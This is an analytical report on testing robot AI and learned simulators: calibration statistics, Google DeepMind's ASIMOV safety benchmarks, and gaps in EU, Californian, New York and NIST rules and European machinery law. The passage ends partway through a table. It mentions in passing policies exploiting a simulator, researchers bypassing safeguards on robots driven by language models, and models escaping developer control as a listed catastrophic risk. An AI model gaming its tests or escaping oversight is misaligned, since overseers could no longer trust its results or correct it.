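A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting how often they fail. Suppose three policies have real failure rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent, and a developer tests them in two simulators.

| Policy | Real failure rate | Pessimistic simulator | Optimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 4% |

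Both simulators put the policies in the right order, so a developer who only wants to know which policy to keep working on can use either simulator and will pick policy A.

Suppose the developer will release any policy that fails in at most 2 percent of attempts. Using the pessimistic simulator, the developer correctly rejects all three, although the predicted failure rates are far off. Using the optimistic one, the developer releases A and B. In 1,000 attempts with each policy, the developer expects 10 failures from A and 20 from B but gets about 50 and 100.

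The usual statistics don't catch this. Choromanski and colleagues use two. One is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 whenever predicted and real success rates lie on any rising straight line. The other, the mean maximum rank violation, measures errors of order:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0]

Here n is the number of policies and R is a policy's real success rate. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages those differences. A simulator that swapped A and B but placed C correctly would score (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. Both simulators in the table have a perfect MMRV of 0 and correlation of 1, even though one overstates A's failure rate sixfold and the other understates it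 fivefold.

In the study of changed conditions, the MMRV was 0.06. That is low, but any value above zero means the simulator tied or misordered at least one pair.

A developer can try to correct the simulator's numbers. If real tests of A and B show that the optimistic simulator understates failures by a factor of five, multiplying its 4 percent for C by five gives the right answer. But this requires real tests, and the factor may change with a new object, a new room or a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator. The direction of the error can also change. The Veo-based simulator was too pessimistic, whereas Yin and colleagues' demonstration-trained models were too optimistic, so a learned simulator won't necessarily err on the safe side.

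Real testing has an awkward arithmetic of its own when failures are rare. If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it completes n independent attempts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

which is the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence. After 80 flawless trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 4 percent. After 1,600 it could be about 0.19 percent, and a robot that did 100 tasks a day at that rate would fail every five days or so. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flawless trials, and the developer has to start again if a software update changes the policy. Choromanski and colleagues note that statistically meaningful measurements of policies with many tasks can require hundreds of thousands of real trials.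 It is easy to see why developers want a simulator that gets the absolute numbers right.

### Does the model notice the danger?

Other benchmarks test judgement. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series checks whether a model recognises that a scene, request or action could hurt someone. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built version 2.0 from American hospitals' injury reports and the limits that apply to industrial robots (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025).

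One part consists of 319 written scenarios. In an example based on a real case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother immediately. The model must predict the most likely injury, its severity, how the action would change the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. Another part uses 287 short generated videos, and the model must identify, among other things, the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. The third part pairs 164 images with descriptions of the robot's limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model must point to objects the robot could safely handle.

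On the written risks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. The models were worse at judging actions, where the top score for predicting an action's effect was 74 percent. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percent lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 percent lower. On the images, the models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, most often by misjudging what their gripper could hold.

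Timing was difficult too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about a metre in that time, so an error of that size can mean hitting a person instead of stopping short of them.

These figures are for models from September 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Google also used Gemini to write the scenarios and its own Veo 3 to generate the videos, which might favour Gemini, the model family with the smallest drop on video. High accuracy on the yes-or-no question would mean less than it seems to, because only 94 of the 287 videos contain a realistic injury, and a model that always answered "no risk" would be right 67 percent of the time.

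Some of the weaknesses appear to be fixable. All the models improved when they had more computation for reasoning before answering. Jindal and colleagues also trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 extra examples with worked reasoning, and it had a lower violation rate than any of the major models. The training and test images came from the same generation process, so the result may not carry over to real photographs.

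Google's 2026 successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, matches real use better than a multiple-choice question about a pill. Introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests a model that supervises a robot by calling other software, including the vision-language-action model that moves the arms. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities that the test covers: refusing tasks that exceed the robot's limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, not assigning the arm-control model tasks it is unlikely to manage, and asking a human when an instruction is unclear.

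Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report significant gains for Google's newest supervising model in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also say the model stopped a humanoid when a person approached and resumed work once the area was clear. The model was also tested on a related skill, finding the exact moment in a video when something important happens. It was 91.3 percent accurate and 0.96 seconds off on average. One of their examples is knowing when to stop pouring coffee, where a one-second delay is long enough to overfill a cup. The model correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached 57.4 percent of the time.

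In the model card published the same day, Google DeepMind (2026) treats content safety separately. It reports that the new model complies with Google's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, but makes significant gains on the physical tests, so one kind of safety can evidently improve without the other.

Other groups have written their own tests. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how robots understand and respond to risk, cites tests of safe planning (SafeAgentBench), responses to hazardous instructions (AgentSafe) and home inspection (HomeSafeBench). A regulator would struggle to compare robots whose makers had each chosen a different benchmark.

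Even a robot with a perfect score could notice a danger and fail to avoid it, because its arm may be too slow to stop. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind describes combining semantic, physical and operational safeguards like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, and says that "no single slice is a perfect barrier". The ASIMOV scores mainly concern the semantic safeguards.

### Is any benchmark good enough for safety-critical use?

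Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for policymakers to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. They describe current evaluation as a research patchwork in which high scores can hide weak physical reasoning or poor robustness. The LIBERO-Plus results strongly support the point about robustness, since a robot policy can score near the top of the standard benchmark and still fail a third of its attempts when someone moves a camera.

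The best evidence against the brief is the Veo study, which it omits. The study shows that a learned simulator can rank real robot policies, predict which changes will reduce their performance most and find hazards that turn out to be real. The field is also moving faster than the word "patchwork" suggests. Two more tests have appeared since the brief came out in July 2026. *Last Exam* replaced opinions about physics with measurements, and ASIMOV-Agentic tests supervision of a robot rather than quiz answers.

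None of this overturns the claim, however. Someone approving a robot for use near people needs to know its absolute success rates, which the Veo-based simulator got wrong. *Last Exam* and the ASIMOV tests are not designed to predict a failure rate in use.

It is worth warning against approving a system on the basis of one benchmark, because developers advertise benchmark scores and a busy procurement officer may well rely on them. Sensible engineers already know not to approve a car or a surgical robot this way. A general benchmark could hardly be adequate for every use, because adequacy depends on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

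The claim is also too sweeping in one respect, because benchmarks are already a good basis for deciding not to deploy a policy. They are much weaker evidence that a policy is fit to deploy. A score of 9.8 percent with a moved camera is reason enough to keep a policy out of any job where the camera moves, even without a validated failure rate.

Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field testing. That is sensible, but field tests aren't enough on their own either, because of the 3/n problem and because nobody should make a child run in front of a robot as a test. Choromanski and colleagues suggest combining large-scale testing in simulation with careful, small-scale testing on hardware, which is probably the only practical approach. The Stanford brief adds that someone other than the developer should run the evaluation and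 choose the test conditions, a requirement that Choromanski and colleagues' own study does not meet.

A convincing counterexample to the Stanford claim would require a kind of test not described above, in which an outside group publishes a predicted failure rate for one robot in one defined setting, lets the robot work there for thousands of hours, and then counts the failures.

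## Which AI laws and risk frameworks leave these systems out?

Most frameworks written for general-purpose AI leave out models that only move a robot. This is usually a side effect of two tests, which consider what a model can generate and how much computing went into training it. A chat model that steers a robot passes both tests, but only because it can chat. Some world models are covered and others are not, depending on details that have little to do with whether their physics is right.

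### How the EU decides that a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition does not require the tasks to involve language. A single model that can fold laundry, load a dishwasher and change a light bulb in an unfamiliar house arguably meets it.

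"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a quicker test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. A common approximation for language models is

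C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For a model the size of π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 5 trillion tokens.

Training on robot recordings rarely takes that much compute. LingBot-VLA was trained on 20,000 hours of teleoperation. Assuming 50 recorded steps a second and 300 tokens of image data per step, that is about 1.1 trillion tokens. As a rough estimate, one pass through them with a model of π0's size would take 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Five passes would exceed it, and so might the earlier training on web data if the same company did it.

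The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), and this hypothetical robot model would have exceeded it. The Commission explains in a footnote that the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic and non-profit groups, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The footnote does not mention robots.

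The condition about outputs is the bigger obstacle, because a model can't meet it by using more compute. The Commission argues that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of capabilities. It also includes image and video generators, because they can produce flexible content for many purposes, but it doesn't list motor commands as a qualifying output.

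The test can therefore give different results for two robots that load a dishwasher equally well, depending on how their models represent movement. RT-2 encoded its movements as text tokens, so a lawyer could argue that it generates text, particularly since the Commission counts computer code as text. That argument doesn't work for π0, which computes its movements as continuous numbers.

The test is only indicative, and the European Commission says on its questions-and-answers page that it is "not an absolute rule". A model that passes is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while an exceptionally versatile model can still be general-purpose without passing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base enforcement on them, so a robotics company whose model fails the test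 has little reason to comply voluntarily with the rules for general-purpose models.

The test appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's web page for the document, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision in April 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²³ FLOP on 30 July. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but this is probably a mistake about the year rather than a sign of a new version, because the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

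### Video from text, video from actions

The European Commission lists a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as an example that falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model. This sounds like a world model, but the example applies only if the model cannot generate text, speech, images from text or video from text, and is good at only a narrow set of tasks. A large world model that generates explorable scenes from a written prompt does not meet the first condition, so it is probably a general-purpose model.

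If a model takes actions as input instead of text, its developer can fall outside wording that, read literally, covers only text-to-video models. Google DeepMind's Veo-based simulator, for example, generates video from camera images and planned arm positions.

Google probably couldn't use this argument, because Veo began as a text-to-video generator. Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large training run onwards, unless another company significantly modifies it. A company that trained an action-to-video simulator from scratch would have a much better case.

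Many robot developers start from someone else's model. The Commission treats such a developer as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The hypothetical 20,000 hours of robot training would use less compute than that. The original developer still has duties, but they concern the model as it was released, before it was trained to control a robot.

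The same problem arises in biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a large model that generates proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but that its status as a general-purpose model is doubtful because the rules tie generality to human language. ESM3 has a stronger case for inclusion than a robot model does, since the EU explicitly wants developers to assess biological risks. If ESM3 may not qualify, a movement planner has little chance of doing so.

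Measuring generality directly would not necessarily help. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes testing models in four cognitive domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The study narrows these down from 14 abilities, drawing on theories of human intelligence. None of the four covers physical skill, so a robot that could do any household chore might still score badly. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open how far an assessment should consider the system around a model. It also quotes an earlier report that defines an AI model as "an operative abstraction of a parcel of the world". That definition fits a world model better than it fits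 most chatbots.

### What a covered world model's developer must do

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

The information a developer must give other companies could help someone who wants to train delivery robots in a simulated city. According to the European Commission, it must cover the model's intended tasks and the type, origin and curation of its data. A careful buyer might notice that nearly all the street footage came from dry places. But the Commission's list of basic duties doesn't include a test of physical accuracy, so the developer can fully comply without measuring, for example, the friction when a simulated car brakes.

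A simulator that never leaves its developer's servers may not be covered, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This would seem to exempt most learned simulators. However, the Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A robotaxi company that cannot train its cars without its simulated city would struggle to argue that the simulator is inessential, but it could argue that training a car's software is development in the ordinary sense. Both readings are plausible, and the argument only matters if the simulator is a general-purpose model.

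The AI Act's transparency rules apply to a wider group of systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, chatbots must disclose that they are AI and generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Mayer Brown notes a possible exemption for strictly technical industrial output that only a few professionals see. The simulated streets in a carmaker's training software might qualify, and marking them would make little difference because the engineers already know they are artificial.

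### Which catastrophes count in the Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes further duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

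CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a provider following the Code must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

A robot dropping a glass or crushing a hand does not fit any of these. The Code still covers some physical accidents, because providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that the examples in the Code's first appendix range from major accidents to threats to critical sectors. The same appendix lists the ability to control physical systems as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk. If a chat model steered the cranes at a large port, its developer would have to consider whether a failure could close the port.

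A developer must always assess the risk of cyberattacks, but it assesses the risk of crane accidents only if it identifies that risk in its own search for further risks. With this discretion, a developer that thinks of its product as a chatbot may overlook crane accidents.

The relevant chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is also for providers of models "and not AI systems". The AI Act draws this distinction in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. The recital, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, treats a model as a component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. By that logic, a chat model becomes a system when someone adds cameras, motors and a control program. The Code expects the model's developer to consider software that others may foreseeably build around the model, but it places no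 duty on the company that connects the model to a robot arm.

### American thresholds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is a thousand times the EU's indicative figure and nearly 5,000 times the compute in the robot example. The model must also have been designed for "generality of output", and the developer of a movement planner could easily argue that its model was not. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so nearly all robotics start-ups would be exempt from them even if their models exceeded the compute threshold.

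SB 53's definition of harm is just as narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault or theft. A robot that misjudges a wet floor and knocks someone over does none of these things, because assault requires a deliberate act.

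One provision covers smaller accidents by requiring developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even a single injury. A humanoid steered by a frontier chat model could trigger this duty if it ignored its operator and hurt someone, but not if it were running a small vision-language-action model instead.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations but set the level of harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Either version would have little effect on a company whose only product is a robot-control model.

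### Frameworks without a compute threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a broader approach in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework covers machine-based systems whose outputs influence "real or virtual environments", including robots, planners and learned simulators of any size. It defines safety by whether a system endangers life, health, property or the environment, and recommends simulation, testing in realistic conditions and the ability to shut a system down.

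NIST's framework defines validation in a way that suits learned simulators. The definition, borrowed from an international quality standard, calls for objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". This is close to what Zhang and colleagues want for simulated environments. But the framework is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds, such as how closely simulated friction must match friction on a real road.

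NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024 to supplement the main framework, focuses much more on content. It lists 12 risks, including weapons information, hateful or abusive material, privacy, intellectual property and confabulation, its term for confident falsehoods. A generated video of a plate that survives a fall is arguably a confabulation. The profile has no heading for injuries caused by a moving machine. The main framework does include physical safety, so a company might miss that risk if it treated the profile as a complete checklist instead of using both documents.

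The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment that imposes no duties, but governments use it to decide which risks to focus on. More than 100 experts contributed, with nominations from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report covers general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, and focuses on risks linked to the most capable of them. It groups these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A specialised planner that misdirects a forklift is outside the report's subject, even though the same error by a chat model could count as a malfunction.

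Company policies follow a similar pattern. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini Robotics models. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. It sets none for moving safely near people, which the ASIMOV benchmarks and the robotics model cards cover separately. But Google uses the framework to decide when a capability is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and the framework doesn't require them in response to a poor ASIMOV score.

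### Four systems under the same definitions

The table applies the EU and Californian definitions to four hypothetical systems. The amounts of compute are assumptions, chosen to show which systems each definition covers.

| System | EU general-purpose model? | EU systemic-risk model? | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model that writes commands for a robot (2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Yes. It generates text and is above 10²³ FLOP. | Presumed, because it is above 10²⁵ FLOP. | Yes |
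| Vision-language-action model (2 × 10²² FLOP) | Probably not. It has too little compute and outputs movements. | No, unless it first qualifies as general-purpose and the Commission designates it. | No |
| Text-to-video world model (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Probably, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. | Not presumed, but the Commission could designate it. | No |
| Planner that outputs only movements (10²⁴ FLOP) | Probably not. It has enough compute but the wrong kind of output. | No, unless it first qualifies as general-purpose and the Commission designates it. | No |

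NIST's main framework would cover every row.

The planner has ten times the compute needed for the EU's indicative test for general-purpose AI, and it might be controlling a two-armed machine in a hospital, but it doesn't meet the test because it doesn't generate text. It could still qualify if its developer showed that it performs a wide range of distinct tasks, but the developer has little incentive to do so because the main result would be more paperwork.

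The chat model is in every category, yet its developer might assess all four of the Code's compulsory risks without considering how the model is most likely to injure someone, for example when the robot hands a person a knife.

More training compute could change some of these answers. A text-to-video world model would reach the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk with twice the assumed compute. The vision-language-action model could pass 10²³ FLOP with five times as much training, but it would still output movements.

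### Embodiment gain

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why rules based on training miss physical risk. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, disputes the assumption that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it. If that were true, a developer could test a model before release and know roughly what it can do.

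They argue that a growing share of capability comes from what users add to a model, such as extra computing time to work on an answer, tools, or restricted assets like classified data. Embodiment gain is the improvement from connecting a model to physical sensors and actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. This changes the model's abilities from "merely informational to physical", and its risks change with them.

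A threshold based on training compute applies equally to a model that controls a small desktop arm and the same model controlling an industrial one, even though the industrial arm can hit much harder. Suppose the desktop arm's moving part weighs 1 kilogram and travels at 0.5 m/s. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 0.125 joules. If the industrial arm's moving part weighs 20 kilograms and travels at 2 m/s, its kinetic energy is 40 joules, or 320 times as much. The model's weights, training data and FLOP count are the same in both machines.

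Developers also cannot test their models in every robot body in advance. Goemans and colleagues call it an elicitation failure when a developer does not discover what its model can do when others use it. They suggest that developers work with hardware manufacturers to understand how customers will use the robots, and want responsibility shared along the supply chain.

The evidence for embodiment gain is weaker than for the paper's other examples. Goemans and colleagues list it among limits that may emerge in coming years and give it two paragraphs, without measuring how much a body adds to any particular risk. They have better evidence for software tools, citing Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. Still, the basic claim about embodiment is hardly speculative, since researchers have already bypassed the safeguards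 on robots driven by language models.

The concept also fits some systems better than others. A chat model has already been used without a body, so it makes sense to ask what changes when it gets one. A vision-language-action model was built to move things from the start, so the relevant questions are which machine it moves, how fast, and near whom. A regulator could ask these without any theory of capability gains.

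Goemans and colleagues answer two objections to their wider argument. The first is that the underlying model still limits what any added equipment can achieve, so the model remains the best place to intervene. They agree that models matter and want to keep model-level rules and add to them. The second is that rules for thousands of downstream systems would be premature and would overstretch regulators. They reply that preparation should start before the current approach fails. Several of them work for a company that would benefit if responsibility moved downstream to robot makers, though they also say that developers must keep assessing their own models.

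### Should these frameworks cover machines at all?

A defender of the current rules could accept all of this and still argue that these frameworks exist for catastrophes that ordinary law is badly placed to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic. A robot that breaks someone's wrist is a defective or badly used machine, and legislators dealt with those long before chatbots existed. Requiring every robotics start-up to write a copyright policy would not make its robots less likely to injure people.

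The Code's drafting history partly supports this. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts included violations of fundamental rights in the core list of systemic risks. The drafters later moved them to a secondary category, explaining that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about and that companies further down the chain should take responsibility for those. The same reasoning applies at least as well to robots, since a model developer in California cannot know how close a Danish warehouse lets people walk to its machines.

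Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that product liability, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), consumer protection and sector-specific rules often make system providers responsible already. The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on how a system is used rather than on compute. But the rules for systems built into regulated products do not apply until 2 August 2028, and the EU has largely moved machinery into a separate regime.

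This defence works well where one identifiable machine injures one person, but it is weaker when thousands of machines share a model. AgiBot shipped an estimated 9,700 humanoids in six months. If a faulty update caused one in every hundred to injure someone, 97 people would be hurt, nearly twice the number in California's definition of catastrophe. But the injuries would happen in separate kitchens and workshops, and SB 53 counts harm from a single incident. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of risk monoculture, in which a subtle flaw in one dominant model appears everywhere the model is used. It plausibly belongs in a framework about large-scale harm, even though each accident looks like a matter for product law.

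The defence also depends on the other laws applying to the right company. A robot maker that licenses a chat model in the EU can usually obtain documentation of its training data, capabilities and limitations, because the model is general-purpose. If the same maker licenses a vision-language-action model below the threshold, these provisions don't give it that right. It must negotiate for the information in its contract, so it would know less about the model that moves the robot's arm than about the chat model.

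## Does European machinery law cover what the AI Act leaves out?

European machinery law covers the finished robot fairly well but barely covers how it was trained. From 20 January 2027, robots will have to meet binding rules on how they move, how they avoid people and who supervises them. These rules apply regardless of training compute or type of output, so they cover machines that the rules for general-purpose models miss, such as robots that cannot generate text. But they contain almost nothing about training data or simulators, and the requirements that should fill this gap need not apply until 2 August 2028.

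### How machinery left the high-risk regime

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and if the product's own law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they take effect for products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, only when the EU writes them into the product's own law.

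Machinery was the first entry in Section A. The maker of a robot that used AI to detect people would have had to manage AI-specific risks, train the system on data that met quality criteria, keep documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I and postpones the high-risk duties for all Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Some legal commentary still describes the earlier position, and the EU's consolidated copy of the Machinery Regulation, dated 29 May 2026, does not include the changes.

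Under the new Article 2(2), very little of the AI Act now applies to a high-risk system in a machine:

- Article 6(1) determines whether the system is high-risk.
- Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real conditions before sale, under a plan agreed with an authority.
- Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other EU laws and set transitional and review rules.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised trial schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, apply only once machinery law contains the high-risk requirements.

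Nothing on this list requires a company to show that its person detector works. But the restriction covers only high-risk systems, so on a literal reading the AI Act's other rules, such as those on chatbots and general-purpose models, still apply to the rest of the robot's software.

### What the Commission must write, and by when

The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which sets the health and safety requirements for machines. It will do this through delegated acts, rules it adopts under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.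 The Commission must ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act.

The delegated acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028", so manufacturers must be following the new rules by that date and the Commission has to adopt them earlier. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two. The Commission would need to adopt the rules by about 2 June 2028, or 2 April to allow for an extension. Even the April date would give manufacturers almost no time to redesign a product.

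Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has no fallback. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's own requirements do not return to fill the gap.

### What machinery law requires from January 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, its maker must assess the risks, remove hazards through design where possible, protect people from the hazards that can't be removed, and warn users about any risks that are left.

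Several requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the way the maker intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. If the machine changes its own settings as it learns, the maker must prevent any change that could create a hazard. Where relevant, the machine must also inform its operators of what it is about to do and why. That could be difficult for a vision-language-action model, which computes movements directly and may not produce reasons for them.

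Depending on the risk assessment, a mobile machine that works without constant human control must stay in an enclosed, guarded zone or detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely and receive alerts about danger. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

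Self-propelled machines must brake safely under "all the operating, load, speed, ground and gradient conditions allowed for". A company that allows its robot to work on wet floors therefore can't excuse a collision by saying that its simulator used dry-floor friction, even though the law doesn't regulate the simulator itself.

The requirements are broad, and none sets a maximum rate at which a detector may miss people. They are mandatory, but if an objective can't be met with the state of the art, the maker has to come as close as it can. They also depend on the maker being able to say what the machine is for. The definition of machinery refers to parts joined "for a specific application", and the risk assessment starts from the intended use. This approach suits a palletising robot much better than a humanoid sold as a general helper.

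The regulation excludes many machines. It does not apply to vehicles that fall under EU vehicle-approval law, including robotaxis, although it does cover a robot arm mounted on a van. It excludes drones to the extent that aviation law covers the same safety requirements. It also excludes machines specially made for military or police use, and research machines made for temporary use in laboratories. Household appliances are excluded if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives. This exclusion probably applies to a robot vacuum cleaner, but it is less clear whether it applies to a home humanoid. The regulation does not cover a learned simulator on a developer's server, since the simulator has no moving parts and performs no safety function in a machine.

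### Does a trained detector evolve?

Most makers can assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require an outside assessment. Two cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

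The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour (Cristal Standards, 2025), and IBF Solutions reports industry complaints that this uncertainty makes it harder to choose a software design. For example, many person detectors are neural networks that a company trains once and then freezes. A narrow reading excludes these networks because their behaviour stays the same after sale, while a broad reading includes them because they acquired that behaviour through machine learning. The references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" support the narrow reading. But a safety regulator has good reason to prefer the broad one, because a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

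The choice of reading affects who has to check the detector.

| | A frozen network counts as self-evolving | It does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | Outside assessment | Outside assessment, unless the detector follows official EU standards that cover all the relevant requirements |
| Detector built in by the robot's maker | Outside assessment of that system only | The maker's own check, if nothing else in the robot requires an outside assessment |

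The case in the bottom-right cell should worry regulators most. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product can be high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If the robot doesn't need one, its detector is not high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028 will not apply to it. Whether they apply could therefore depend on an undefined phrase in machinery law.

A planner that moves a robot's arms may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category on either reading. The two machine-learning categories cover systems that ensure safety functions, such as stopping for a person, whereas a planner directs the robot's work. The AI Act's amended definition would probably still make the planner a safety component, because its failure could endanger people, but it would not be high-risk without a compulsory outside assessment. The general machinery requirements would still apply, including the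 rule that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

The Commission could close this gap without new legislation by adding categories to the list of machines that must have outside assessment. A category must present a serious inherent risk and meet one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Humanoid robots could plausibly qualify. But the Commission must also consider accident data for at least the previous four years, and there is little such data for machines that only began to ship in large numbers in 2025.

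### One warehouse robot, five periods

Suppose a company sells a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse where people also walk. Its cameras feed a neural network, and the robot brakes when the network detects a person. The company built this detector itself and trained it once, partly on scenes from a learned simulator. Assume the authorities take the broad reading and treat the detector as self-evolving.

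| Robot first sold | Machinery law | AI Act rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive | None apply yet |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with outside assessment of the detector | None apply yet |
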